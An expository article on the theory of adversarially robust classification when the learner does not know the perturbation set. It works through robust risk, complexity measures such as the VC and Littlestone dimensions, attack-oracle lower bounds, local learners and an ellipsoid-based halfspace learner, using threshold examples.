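# Robust learning when the perturbation set is unknown to the learner

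## What does it mean to learn robustly without knowing the perturbations?

Adversarially robust learning is the study of machine learning classifiers that stay correct when someone deliberately alters their inputs. Researchers showed around 2013 that noise too faint to see could make an accurate neural network mislabel a photograph, and later that small stickers on a traffic sign could fool a self-driving car's vision system. Montasser (2023) starts from both cases in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*. Inputs altered in this way are usually called adversarial examples.

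No classifier can withstand every alteration, since an adversary who could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog would always win. A defence therefore has to specify which alterations the adversary may make. Practitioners call this specification a threat model. Theorists formalise it as a perturbation set U, which assigns to each input x the set U(x) of altered inputs the adversary may present in its place.

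For images, people want robustness to every change that a viewer would not notice. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) describes this set as "images that are indistinguishable to the human eye". Nobody knows how to write it down as a formula, so most work substitutes a norm ball of fixed radius. With the ℓ∞ norm, U(x) contains every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some amount γ. According to Montasser and colleagues, researchers settle for such simple sets partly because training requires an explicit one. Norm balls match human perception poorly. A photograph shifted sideways by two pixels, for example, looks the same to a person but may lie far outside the ball. Locus Lab (2020), a machine-learning group at Carnegie Mellon University, likewise complained that attacks had come to resemble real-world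 transformations while defences had largely failed to move beyond mathematically convenient sets.

Assuming a very large perturbation set for safety does not solve the problem. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner) cites several studies in which robustness to a type of perturbation that did not suit the task lowered ordinary accuracy.

### Robust risk, and what "unknown" means

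Let inputs come with labels +1 or −1, and let D be the unknown distribution that produces labelled examples (x, y). The robust risk of a predictor h is

$$R_U(h; D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\sup_{z \in U(x)} \mathbb{1}[h(z) \neq y]\,\right].$$

The indicator is 1 when h mislabels z. The supremum selects the worst input in U(x), and the expectation averages over random examples, so the robust risk is the probability that h mislabels at least one permitted perturbation of a random example. The adversary can change the input x but not its label y. If U(x) contains only x, the robust risk is the ordinary error rate.

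Threshold functions on a line illustrate this. The threshold at a labels x as +1 if x ≥ a and as −1 otherwise. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over two intervals, from 0 to 4 with the label −1 and from 6 to 10 with the label +1. The adversary may move an input by up to r in either direction, so U(x) = [x − r, x + r]. If r = 0.5, the threshold at 4.1 makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs, but the adversary can push any input between 3.6 and 4 across it. Those inputs make up 5% of the data, so the threshold's robust risk is 0.05. The threshold at 5 has a robust risk of zero.

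A problem is realizable if some predictor in the class has zero robust risk. In the agnostic setting, no such predictor is guaranteed, and the learner competes with the best predictor in the class. The toy problem is realizable at r = 0.5 but not at r = 2, where the perturbations make the two stretches overlap, so no threshold has a robust risk below 0.25. Realizability depends on both U and the data, so a learner who does not know U cannot check it from the data alone.

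The standard definition of learning is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. The learner receives m examples drawn independently from a distribution D. It robustly learns a class H of predictors if, for every D, with probability at least 1 − δ, its output has robust risk within ε of the lowest robust risk in H. The sample complexity is the smallest m that achieves this for a given ε and δ.

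In the usual setting, the designer knows U in advance and can build the learner around it. Montasser and colleagues instead require a single learner, chosen before U is known, to succeed whatever U turns out to be. On the line, the same procedure must then handle r = 0.5, r = 1, and an adversary who only moves inputs to the right. Lechner and colleagues cover both settings by giving the learner a collection of candidate sets that contains the true one. U is known if the collection has one member, and wholly unknown if it contains every conceivable perturbation set. They call everything in between "uncertain".

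When U is known, the most common method is robust empirical risk minimization (robust ERM), which chooses a predictor in H with the smallest robust error on the training sample. Suppose the sample has 1 and 3.8 labeled −1, and 6.4 and 9 labeled +1. Ordinary ERM can choose any threshold above 3.8 and up to 6.4, while robust ERM at r = 0.5 can choose only those above 4.3 and up to 5.9. This calculation uses r, so a learner that doesn't know U cannot do it directly.

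Robust ERM is a proper learner, which means its output always belongs to H. An improper learner may return something outside H, typically a majority vote of several members. The distinction makes no difference for thresholds, since the majority vote of three thresholds is the middle one, but some other classes can be robustly learned only by an improper learner.

### Four measures of a class

The number of examples or attacks a learner needs depends on how rich the class H is, and the results on unknown perturbations use four measures of richness.

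The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but given two points, no threshold labels the left one +1 and the right one −1. So d = 1, whether the class has ten thresholds or one for every real number. Without an adversary, a class is learnable from random examples exactly when d is finite, and plain ERM learns it.

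Swapping the roles of points and predictors gives the dual VC dimension, d*, which is the largest number of predictors such that every pattern of labels across them occurs at some point. With thresholds at 3 and 7, a point below 3 gets −1 from both, a point above 7 gets +1 from both, and a point between them gets +1 from the first and −1 from the second. The fourth pattern never occurs, so d* = 1 as well. In general, d* is below 2^(d+1). Some classes reach the largest value this bound allows, though for linear classifiers and some neural networks d and d* are equal or polynomially related, as Montasser notes in the thesis. The dual dimension matters because it controls how many voters a small random panel needs for its majority vote to agree closely with that of a much larger panel at every point simultaneously.

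The Littlestone dimension, lit, is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner in the following game. In each round, the adversary presents a point, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary reveals the right one. The adversary may choose points and labels freely, provided that some member of H fits all of them. For example, H might consist of 1,024 thresholds, placed at 1, 2, 3 and so on. The adversary opens with the point 512, which half the thresholds label +1 and half −1, and declares the learner's prediction wrong, whatever it was. That leaves 512 candidates, which the adversary can halve nine more times, so lit = 10. With a threshold at every real number, d is still 1 but lit is infinite, because the adversary can always choose another point between the highest known −1 and the lowest known +1.

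Thresholds remain the running example because of this gap between d and lit. A learner that finds out about U from successful attacks sees points picked by an adversary rather than the random points that the ordinary theory assumes, so its situation is close to the Littlestone game.

The threshold dimension is the largest k for which the class contains k thresholds, meaning k points in some order and k predictors such that the i-th predictor gives +1 to the first i points and −1 to the rest. For the class of 1,024 thresholds it is 1,024. It is at most 2^lit, which this class reaches, and at least log₂ lit, rounded down, so it is finite exactly when lit is. Montasser and colleagues use it to prove lower bounds, since a learner for any class that contains many thresholds faces the difficulty of finding the right one among them.

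### The baseline: what a learner can do when U is known

In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved that a learner that knows U can robustly learn any class with finite VC dimension d, whatever U is, in both the realizable and agnostic settings. For some classes and choices of U, however, the learner must be improper, meaning that it may output a predictor outside the class.

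Their counterexample to proper learning begins with m points spaced so widely that the balls around them do not overlap. For each string of m bits, they build a predictor that outputs +1 everywhere except at one private point in the i-th ball for each i whose bit is 1, where it outputs −1. No two predictors share a private point, so no pair of points can receive all four possible labellings. This means d is at most 1, and the class is very simple by the ordinary measure. But each predictor fails robustly at exactly those of the m points whose bit is 1, so all 2^m patterns of robust success and failure occur among the predictors. A predictor's record on the balls in the sample therefore gives little evidence about its record on the rest.

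Montasser and colleagues build on this to show that for every sample size m there is a class with d at most 1 on which every proper learner fails. For some distribution on which a perfectly robust predictor exists in the class, the learner's output has a robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. They then combine the classes for all m into one that no proper learner can learn from any number of examples. This holds even when the perturbation sets given by U are balls of fixed radius in an ordinary metric. Voting avoids this problem. In the m-point construction the private points never coincide, so the majority vote of any three different members is +1 throughout every ball.

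The failure of robust ERM depends on infinite perturbation sets. If U(x) never contains more than k inputs, the VC dimension of the robust losses is at most of order d log k, so robust ERM works. Montasser credits this bound to Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour. For infinite sets such as norm balls, no bound in terms of d exists. Robust ERM still learns thresholds whatever U is, because each training example rules out the thresholds on one side of some cut-off, which makes the robust losses themselves thresholds in the parameter a.

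The improper learner of 2019 works in stages:

1. It runs robust ERM on every subset of the training sample of a size proportional to d, and pools the resulting predictors.
2. It enlarges the sample with the permitted perturbations of the training points. There may be infinitely many, so it keeps one for each pattern of right and wrong answers across the pool.
3. It applies boosting, a procedure that repeatedly shifts weight towards the points that the current predictors get wrong, until a majority vote is correct on the whole enlarged sample.
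4. It thins the vote to a number of predictors of order d*.

Up to logarithmic factors, this takes on the order of d·d*/ε examples in the realizable setting and d·d*/ε² in the agnostic setting. The bound can be exponential in d because d* can be, though *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) reduces it to linear in d. The first two stages both use U directly, one to compute a robust error and the other to list perturbations, so a learner that doesn't know U cannot run them as they stand.

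Finite VC dimension is sufficient, but Montasser and colleagues also show that it is not necessary. Suppose H contains every possible predictor, so that d is infinite, and the adversary can replace any input with any other. Then only constant predictors can be robust, and in the realizable case a single example determines which constant is right.

### Where existing defences use the perturbation set

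Practical defences differ in how deeply U sits inside them. Montasser and colleagues sort them by the point at which they use it.

Randomized smoothing uses the perturbation set U even after training. To classify an input, it makes many noisy copies, runs the trained network on each and returns the most common answer. The designer chooses the noise to match U. For perturbations bounded in the ℓ2 norm (Euclidean distance), the noise is Gaussian with equal spread in every direction. Changing U means changing the noise, and therefore the deployed predictor. Certified training uses U only during training, when the designer builds it into the loss function, but changing U still means deriving a new loss.

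Adversarial training is the method least tied to the perturbation set U. At each step, an attack procedure searches for a perturbation that fools the current network, and the network then trains on what the attack found. One common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most increases the network's loss and pulls it back into U(x) whenever it strays outside. Only the attack contains U, so in principle an engineer could replace the attack without changing the rest of the training code. This makes adversarial training the natural model for learning with an unknown set. However, when Montasser and colleagues wrote in 2021, nobody had proved that adversarial training yields predictors that withstand future perturbations from U, or even future attacks by the same PGD procedure, and experiments with deep networks had shown that the common forms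 of it often do not.

### Forms of access

A learner that has no direct access to the perturbation set U needs something else to learn from. Lechner and colleagues observe that random examples are not enough when U is unrestricted and the predictor must always answer. The alternatives differ in how much they reveal about U and who has to supply that information. With a perfect attack oracle, for example, the learner doesn't need direct access to U, but Montasser and colleagues point out that someone still has to program U into the oracle, and that such an oracle is generally intractable even for simple sets. They conclude that the theory should account for what it takes to get information about U, for example by measuring oracle complexity, the number of calls a learner makes to the oracle.

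Two rows of the table, the known family and abstention, are not channels of information about the attacks. The learner knows the family before it starts, and abstention loosens the requirement on its output. Some results combine rows. For example, Lechner and colleagues give a learner both a family and a perfect oracle. The last column uses the earlier example on the line, with r = 0.5 and training points 3.8 (label −1) and 6.4 (label +1), and assumes the true labelling is the threshold at 5.

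| Form of access | What the learner has to work with | On the line |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | Labelled inputs, unaltered | 3.8 is −1 and 6.4 is +1; nothing about r |
| Perturbations of the training points | Altered versions of training inputs, taken from U | 3.8 may turn up as 4.2 |
| Perfect attack oracle | For any predictor and example, a permitted perturbation that fools the predictor, or a certificate that none exists | For the threshold at 4 and the point 3.8, it returns 4.1; for the threshold at 5, it certifies robustness |
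| Imperfect attacker | An attack procedure that may miss successful perturbations; the aim becomes low error against this attacker | It may find nothing against the threshold at 4, although 4.1 would succeed |
| Local queries | For a hypothesis and a ball around a training point, a "yes" if the hypothesis matches the true labelling throughout the ball, or else a counterexample | For the threshold at 4 and the ball of radius 1 around 3.8, the answer is the counterexample 4.5 |
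| Known family of candidate sets | A collection of perturbation sets, one of which is the true U | U(x) is [x − r, x + r] for some r between 0 and 1 |
| Abstention | No further information, but permission to decline altered inputs without penalty | The predictor declines to label anything strictly between 3.8 and 6.4, at the price of errors on the few unaltered inputs there |

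## Are labelled examples enough?

Labelled examples are not enough, even for a learner that has narrowed U down to two candidates. A problem with only two inputs proves this. Half the probability lies on the input −3, which has the label 1, and half on the input 3, which has the label 0. (Labels 1 and 0 stand in for +1 and −1 here, and the threshold at t labels x as 1 if x ≤ t and as 0 otherwise.) The candidates are:

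- **Candidate A:** the adversary can move −3 by up to 5 in either direction but cannot move 3.
- **Candidate B:** the adversary can move 3 by up to 5 in either direction but cannot move −3.

Under A, the input −3 can be moved anywhere from −8 to 2, so the threshold at 2.5 has zero robust risk. Under B, the input 3 can be moved anywhere from −2 to 8, so the threshold at −2.5 has zero robust risk. The problem is therefore realizable in both cases. In both cases, the training sample contains only copies of −3 with the label 1 and 3 with the label 0, so adding more copies gives the learner no more information about U.

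A and B require different labels for the input 0. Under A, 0 is a possible perturbation of −3, so a robust predictor must label it 1. Under B, it is a possible perturbation of 3, so the label must be 0. A predictor that chooses 1 has a robust risk of at least 0.5 under B, and one that chooses 0 has a robust risk of at least 0.5 under A. This holds for every function on the line, not just thresholds, so using an improper learner doesn't help. Tossing a coin for the label of 0 doesn't help either, because the learner still fails with probability at least one half under one of the candidates.

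Handwritten digits can produce the same conflict. Lengthening the top stroke of a 1 gradually turns it into a 7, passing through a figure that could be either. That figure should count as a 1 if attackers lengthen the strokes of 1s, but as a 7 if they shorten the strokes of 7s. Clean examples of both digits are not enough to determine which label is correct.

A family of perturbation sets is totally ordered if, of any two sets in it, one is at least as demanding as the other for every predictor in the class. If the problem is realizable, a learner can handle one such family from examples alone, as a later section explains. Lechner and colleagues show in their Observation 2 that for some unions of two such families, every learner that has only examples fails, even for a class of VC dimension 1. Their proof uses the same two inputs, −3 and 3. In one family, the adversary can move inputs at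 or below 0 by a distance r and inputs above 0 by r/2, and in the other family the distances are swapped. They set r = 4, which makes the two reachable intervals touch at a point, so their example is realizable only if the intervals exclude their endpoints. Candidates A and B avoid this complication. They also prove the same result, because each on its own is a family with one member, which is trivially ordered.

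One call to a perfect attack oracle is enough to tell A from B. The learner submits the threshold at 2.5 and the example 3 with its label 0. Under A, 3 cannot move, so the oracle certifies that the threshold is robust there. Under B, the oracle returns some input between −2 and 2.5, which the threshold wrongly labels 1. The learner then knows which of the two thresholds to output. One call suffices only because there are so few candidates. Lechner and colleagues give a richer collection of perturbation sets for which no finite number of calls is enough.

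### Why not train for the largest set?

A cautious engineer might train for both candidates at once. Under the combined set, −3 can be moved anywhere from −8 to 2, and 3 anywhere from −2 to 8. These intervals overlap between −2 and 2, where no predictor can give an input both labels, so the lowest possible robust risk is 0.5. Thresholds at 2.5, −2.5 and 100 all achieve this, although the threshold at 100 labels every realistic input 1 and is wrong on half of the unaltered data. Robust ERM for the combined set could return any of the three.

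In other problems, training for too large a set forces mistakes on unaltered inputs. In the earlier example, the inputs from 0 to 4 had the label −1 and those from 6 to 10 had the label +1. The threshold at 5 classifies them all correctly and withstands shifts of up to 1. If the engineer trains for shifts of up to 6 instead, every input can cross 5, so that threshold has a robust risk of 1. The best thresholds for r = 6 lie at 0 or below, or at 10 or above. They give practically every input the same label, so the robust risk falls to 0.5 but the error on unaltered inputs rises to 0.5. If real attackers never shift an input by more than 0.5, the engineer has halved the accuracy with no gain in robustness, because the threshold at 5 already withstood those shifts.

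Training for a large set works when the candidates are ordered and the problem is realizable. The learner can then choose the most demanding set that some predictor in the class withstands on the whole sample. In the two-input example, one threshold withstands A and another withstands B, but none withstands both.

### Learning from the full perturbation sets of the training points

The learner might instead receive the perturbation set of each training example along with its label. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, define a local learner as one whose training data consist of triples (x, y, U(x)). It knows the class H but knows nothing about U beyond the training points. This is enough in the two-input example, because the learner can tell from U(−3) alone whether A or B is true. In most problems, though, the test inputs differ from the training inputs,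 and the local learner has never seen their perturbation sets.

Robust ERM, adversarial training and the improper learner from 2019 are local because they use the perturbation set U only on the training points, but randomized smoothing is not local.

Local access is enough to learn any class of finite VC dimension d, whatever U is. This already followed from the 2019 learner, but *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) gives a much shorter proof and a better bound. The paper assumes the learner knows U, but its algorithm uses U only to run robust ERM on training examples, so a local learner can run it too. The algorithm, binomial bagging, applies robust ERM to every subset of the m training examples and takes a majority vote of the resulting 2^m predictors.

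The proof for the realizable setting asks how often the vote fails on an example left out of training:

1. Remove one example (x_i, y_i), form the vote from the remaining examples, and check whether it labels everything in U(x_i) correctly. Let q be the number of examples for which it does not. For each of these, pick a perturbation z_i in U(x_i) that the vote gets wrong.
2. Half of all subsets omit example i, and at least half of the predictors trained on those subsets mislabel z_i. So at least a quarter of all 2^m predictors mislabel z_i. Adding this up over the q examples shows that at least one subset in 16 yields a predictor that mislabels q/5 or more of the chosen perturbations.
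3. Robust ERM labels all of U(x_i) correctly whenever example i is in its subset. A predictor that mislabels z_i must therefore come from a subset without example i. It follows that any one pattern of q/5 or more mistakes can come from at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of the subsets.
4. When q is at least d, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of right and wrong answers on q fixed points. These patterns have to account for a sixteenth of all subsets, which is possible only if

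$$2^{q/5} \le 16\left(\frac{eq}{d}\right)^d.$$

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only polynomially, so q is at most 60d. A fresh random example is statistically equivalent to one left out of the sample, so the expected robust risk after training on m − 1 examples is at most 60d/m.

The perturbations z_i appear only in the proof, so the learner never has to find them. The argument works for any choice of z_i, which is why the bound doesn't depend on U. Voting is essential, as in the counterexample to proper learning, because the vote is wrong on an altered input only if at least half of the predictors are wrong on it.

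To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri take a further vote among predictors trained on longer and longer initial portions of the sample, which requires on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples. In the agnostic setting, they use held-out examples to decide what share of the vote is enough to predict 1, and need on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples. Up to constant factors, ordinary learning without an adversary requires the same number of examples in the worst case in each setting.

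Running robust ERM on all 2^m subsets is impractical. Montasser reaches the same bound in the realizable setting with on the order of d* + log(1/δ) runs, each on a random resample of the training data. Learners that use robust ERM in this way cannot avoid the dependence on d*, because for some classes, a learner that makes fewer than d* runs has a robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it receives.

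### What a local learner cannot learn

For classes of infinite VC dimension, knowing U only on the training sample can be far worse than knowing it everywhere. Montasser and colleagues (2022, Theorem 1) prove this with points arranged in columns. Column n has a top point (n, 1), a middle point (n, 0) and a bottom point (n, −1). Every predictor in the class labels all top points +1 and all bottom points −1. The class contains a predictor for every labelling of the middle points, so its VC dimension is infinite.

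For each column, a coin toss determines U. On heads, the adversary can move the top point to the middle but cannot move the bottom point. On tails, it can move the bottom point to the middle but cannot move the top one. The data consist of the top and bottom points of the first 3m columns, all equally likely, and the learner receives m examples. The problem is realizable, because some predictor in the class gives each middle point the label of the neighbour that can reach it. (U also lets a middle point move to either neighbour. No predictor in the class could withstand that, so unaltered middle points never occur in realizable data.)

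A learner that knows all of U needs no examples, because it can look up which neighbour can reach each middle point and copy that neighbour's label, which it already knows from the class.

A local learner can do this only for columns in its sample. One example reveals the coin toss for its column, because if the top point cannot move to the middle, the bottom point can. But m examples cover at most m of the 3m columns. In each of the others, the learner has to guess the middle label and is wrong half the time. A wrong guess makes one of the two data points in that column vulnerable, so the expected robust risk on an unseen column is at least 1/4. Since at least two thirds of the columns are unseen, the overall expected robust risk is at least 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6.

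This is an average over all the coin tosses, so at least one outcome must give the learner an expected robust risk of 1/6 or more. That outcome defines a perturbation set U on which this learner fails. U can depend on the learner and on the sample size m, but the class is the same for every learner and every m. More data therefore doesn't solve the problem, because for any larger sample there is another U on which the learner fails.

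If the construction stops after N columns, it gives a finite class with VC dimension N, and a local learner will eventually succeed. But with N/3 examples its expected robust risk can still be at least 1/6, while a learner that knows U needs no examples. The worst-case bound of Hanneke and Shaeiri is consistent with this, because it grows with d. For the worst possible U, a local learner needs at most a constant factor more examples than a learner that knows U, but it can need many more when a particular U makes the problem easy.

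Montasser and colleagues also describe a general learner that takes advantage of such cases. Given a possibly altered input z, it finds every original input x that could have been changed into z. It then finds which labels for x are compatible with the training sample, meaning that some predictor in the class is robustly correct on both the sample and x with that label. If only one label is possible, the learner outputs it. If both are possible, it chooses between them using a rule computed in advance from H and U. Given about twice as many examples as any other learner, it has a worst-case expected robust risk at most four times that learner's. In the column problem only one label is ever possible, so it makes no mistakes.

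### Whole sets and single attacks

How hard it is to learn with an unknown U depends on what the learner can find out about it, and the forms of access cannot all be ranked from weakest to strongest. The perfect attack oracle that Montasser and colleagues studied in 2021, for example, accepts examples from outside the training sample. In the column problem, a learner with this oracle that knows which 3m columns the data come from could query the top point of each column and discover every coin toss, which a local learner cannot do.

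On the training points themselves, the local learner has much better access than a learner that relies on attacks. In the first example on the line, with r = 0.5, the training point 3.8 has the label −1. A local learner receives the whole interval from 3.3 to 4.3 and can immediately discard every threshold up to 4.3. An attack on the threshold at 4 might produce only the input 4, which rules out only the thresholds up to 4. If the learner then tried 4.2, the attack could return 4.2. Trying thresholds further apart speeds up the search when many of them are robust. But the range of robust thresholds can be arbitrarily narrow, so a learner that doesn't know U cannot fix in advance a number of attacks that will always be enough to find it.

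For photographs, the set U(x) might contain every picture that a person could not tell apart from the original. A hundred altered copies of a training image are only a hundred members of that set. Adversarial training has the same limitation, since it uses only the perturbations that its attack procedure finds.

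## How many attacks must the learner see?

One call to a perfect attack oracle was enough to tell candidate A from candidate B. Telling more candidates apart takes more calls, and Montasser and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5 that for some very simple classes no fixed number is enough. In their construction, the learner knows everything about the data and all but one fact about U.

### One threshold among 1,024

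The construction on the line puts half the probability on the input 0, labeled −1, and half on the input 1,025, labeled +1. The N = 1,024 grid positions between them are numbered from 1 to 1,024. A threshold labels everything at or above it +1, and the class contains N thresholds, at 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 1,024.5.

There is one candidate perturbation set for each i from 1 to N. Under the i-th candidate, the adversary can move 0 to any position from 1 to i, and 1,025 to any position from i + 1 to N. It can also leave either input unchanged, and it cannot move any other input.

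Each position is therefore within reach of exactly one of the two inputs. A robust predictor has to label positions 1 to i as −1 and the rest as +1, and the only threshold in the class that does so is the one at i + ½. If a predictor mislabels even one position, the adversary can fool it on one of the two inputs, so its robust risk is at least 0.5. The learner therefore has to find i to get below 0.5, and an improper learner has no advantage because the same bound applies to predictors outside the class.

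More data cannot help, because the learner already knows the whole distribution, which does not depend on i. The learner can get information about i only from the oracle, and it can do so by binary search. It first submits the threshold at 512.5 together with the input 0. If the oracle certifies the threshold as robust at 0, i is at most 512, and if it returns an attack, i is at least 513. Each call halves the number of candidates, so ten calls are enough.

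Whether another strategy could be faster depends on which attacks the oracle returns. Suppose the learner submits a predictor that labels every position +1, again with the input 0. Every position from 1 to i is then a successful attack. An oracle that always returned the farthest one would reveal i in a single call. But a perfect attack oracle may by definition return any successful attack, and Montasser and colleagues use one that returns the attack nearest to the original input, which here is position 1. The learner could have predicted this answer, since the adversary can move 0 to position 1 under every candidate.

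The same happens with any other predictor. Let p be the lowest position that the predictor labels +1. When the learner queries the input 0, the oracle returns p if i is at least p, and otherwise certifies robustness. It handles the input 1,025 the same way, using the highest position labeled −1. Every call therefore has at most two possible answers and amounts to a yes-or-no question about i. The oracle can give this little information without adapting to the learner, because its answer depends only on U and the current query.

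The lower bound follows by counting. A learner that makes T calls sees one of at most 2^T sequences of yes-or-no answers, so it can output at most 2^T different predictors, each of which is right for at most one value of i. With five calls, for example, it can succeed on at most 32 of the 1,024 candidates. If i is chosen at random, the learner finds it with probability at most 2^T/N, even if the learner uses randomness. It therefore needs ten calls to succeed every time and nine to succeed half the time, so no strategy does better than binary search against this oracle.

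Theorem 5 itself gives a weaker lower bound of about five calls. The published proof tracks the expected number of candidates that remain possible, and shows only that each call leaves at least a quarter of them on average. This gives a minimum of ½ log₂ N calls instead of log₂ N. Both bounds grow logarithmically with N.

### From thresholds to every class

The proof needs an ordered list of points and a matching list of predictors, but the points don't have to lie on a line. A class of threshold dimension k provides such lists, with points x₁, …, x_k and predictors h₁, …, h_k, where h_i labels the first i points +1 and the rest −1.

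Put half the probability on x₁ with the label +1 and half on x_k with the label −1. For each i from 1 to k − 1, define a perturbation set under which the adversary can move x₁ to any point that h_i labels +1, and x_k to any point that h_i labels −1. (The last predictor, h_k, is no use here because it labels x_k +1.) The points could be photographs with no visible order, since nothing restricts which perturbation sets are possible. The learner again has to find i, and Theorem 5 states that it needs at least

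$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(k-1)$$

calls. The theorem holds for every class, though the perturbation set and the oracle that defeat a learner can depend on the learner.

Montasser and colleagues restate this bound in terms of lit using the inequality k ≥ ⌊log₂ lit⌋, which they trace to Saharon Shelah's work in model theory. The result is a minimum of order log log lit for every class (their Corollary 6), which grows extremely slowly. If lit is 1,024, the inequality guarantees only that k is at least 10, so the bound is ½ log₂ 9 ≈ 1.6, or two calls. To guarantee five calls this way, lit would have to reach 2^258, a 78-digit number.

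The minimum for thresholds is much higher than this general minimum. A class of n thresholds has threshold dimension n and lit = log₂ n (rounded down), so Theorem 5 gives a minimum of about lit/2, and counting answers gives about lit. Corollary 7 states this as a bound of order lit for a class whose VC dimension is 1 however large n is.

If the Littlestone dimension, lit, is infinite, so is the threshold dimension, and the class contains k thresholds for every k. For any limit on the number of oracle calls, there is then some k for which the learner fails. A finite lit is enough for learning, because the learner can give each successful attack as a labelled example to an online learner that makes at most lit mistakes. A class is therefore learnable with a perfect attack oracle exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. These are also the classes that are learnable in the online game,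 where an adversary picks every point.

### What the learner loses by not knowing U

A learner that knows the perturbation set U can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, but a learner with only a perfect attack oracle cannot. The classes it cannot robustly learn include some of the simplest in machine learning. Thresholds on the real line have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension (lit). Halfspaces with more than one feature also have infinite lit, and their VC dimension is finite but somewhat larger. A halfspace is a linear classifier, which outputs the sign of a weighted sum of the input's features. With the inputs (x, 1) and the weights (1, −a), it is the threshold at a.

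Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound implies that a learner given the perturbation set U(x) for each training point can learn real-valued thresholds with at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning requires in the worst case. If the learner can access those sets only through an attack oracle, no fixed number of examples and oracle calls is enough for every U.

In this model, the learner must commit to a number of calls before U is known. Suppose the training points leave a gap of length ℓ between the two labels, and the robust thresholds form an interval of length w inside it. Binary search that tests each midpoint against both neighbouring points succeeds within log₂(ℓ/w) + 1 rounds, with two calls per round. In the earlier example with r = 0.5, the gap ran from 3.8 to 6.4 and the robust thresholds from 4.3 to 5.9, so the midpoint 5.1 is robust and two calls are enough. The learner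 can tell that it has succeeded when both calls return certificates. But w can be arbitrarily small, and if only one threshold is robust, the search may never end.

### Finite precision and the ellipsoid learner

One possible reply to this impossibility result is that computers store numbers with finite precision. With 32 bits there are at most 2^32 thresholds, so lit is at most 32. In general, lit is at most log₂ of the size of a finite class, because an online learner can follow the majority of the predictors that are still possible, and each mistake then eliminates at least half of them. Binary search for a threshold needs only 32 more calls with 64 bits than with 32.

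The reply works well for thresholds but less well for large models. A neural network with a million 32-bit weights can represent at most 2^(32,000,000) predictors, so lit is at most 32 million. This bound is finite but gives little idea of what a practical defence would need. It also covers only mistakes, not computing time, and nobody could take a majority vote over that many networks. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, a 2023 work on a related kind of query, likewise warns that the best online learner can be computationally intractable even when lit is finite.

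For halfspaces, there is a learner that runs in reasonable time. Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, use the ellipsoid method, a standard algorithm for finding a point in a convex set. In the realizable setting it works like this:

1. The weight vectors that are robustly correct on the whole training sample form a convex set, since any weighted average of two such vectors is also robustly correct. The learner starts with an ellipsoid large enough to contain a solution, and takes its centre w as the current halfspace.
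2. It asks the oracle about w on each training example in turn. If the oracle certifies all of them, the learner has found a robust halfspace and stops.
3. Otherwise the oracle returns a perturbation z of some example with label y. Since w mislabels z, y⟨w, z⟩ is zero or negative, whereas y⟨w*, z⟩ is positive for every robust solution w*. (The brackets stand for the weighted sum.) The attack therefore defines a hyperplane with w on one side, or exactly on it, and every robust solution on the other.
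4. The learner discards the half of the ellipsoid that cannot contain a solution, encloses the other half in a new ellipsoid of smaller volume, and repeats from its centre.

With only one unknown number, the ellipsoid is an interval and the procedure is binary search. With n features, the procedure takes on the order of n²b rounds, where b is the number of bits needed to write down a solution, the examples and their perturbations. Each round takes up to m calls for a sample of m examples. For 10 features, 32 bits and 1,000 examples, the total is up to about 3.2 million calls, ignoring constant factors.

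The perturbation sets U(x) can have any shape, even nonconvex or disconnected, because a halfspace that labels every member of a set correctly also labels every weighted average of those members correctly. The same method trains a linear classifier on top of fixed features, even if small changes to an image move those features in irregular ways. It does not extend to a network that also learns its features, because the robust settings of the weights need not form a convex set, so the learner can no longer use an attack to determine which half to discard.

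A better algorithm could not make the number of attacks independent of b. Halfspaces with b-bit weights contain about 2^b thresholds, so by the counting argument, even a learner with unlimited computing power needs about b calls in the worst case. Montasser and colleagues note that the running time also depends on b, even when there is no adversary, unless someone finds an algorithm for linear programming whose number of steps does not depend on the size of the numbers.

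The 2020 paper also shows that the learner doesn't need to know U, but whoever supplies an efficient oracle must have, in effect, an efficient description of it. The construction starts from a separation procedure for convex perturbation sets, which takes x and z and either confirms that z is in U(x) or returns a hyperplane with z on one side and U(x) on the other. The ellipsoid method can use this procedure to find attacks efficiently. Conversely, any efficient way to check whether halfspaces are robust on U(x) yields an approximate separation procedure.

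### The gap between the bounds

Every class needs at least order log log lit calls. A learner that passes each attack to an online learner may have to see as many as lit attacks, so its limit on calls grows at least in proportion to lit, and the gap between the two bounds is doubly exponential. For thresholds, the number of calls needed is near the upper end of this range. Montasser and colleagues ask whether every class needs order lit calls, or whether some other measure of the class determines the number.

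The counting argument shows that log log lit is also far too low for classes of large VC dimension. For example, the class of all labellings of 1,024 points has lit and threshold dimension both equal to 1,024. Suppose the data consist of two of these points, labelled +1 and −1, and the perturbation set assigns each of the other 1,022 points to one of these two. There are 2^1,022 possible assignments, and a robust predictor must match the true one at every point. If a query labels the two data points correctly, the oracle has at most 1,023 possible answers, since it either returns one of the other 1,022 points or certifies robustness. The learner therefore needs at least 1,022/log₂ 1,023 calls, which is just over 102. Unlike the threshold bound, this holds for every oracle, however helpful. For a general class of VC dimension d, the same argument gives a minimum of order d/log d.

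| Class | d | lit | Minimum calls by Theorem 5 | Minimum calls by counting answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 thresholds | 1 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 2^32 thresholds | 1 | 32 | 16 | 32 |
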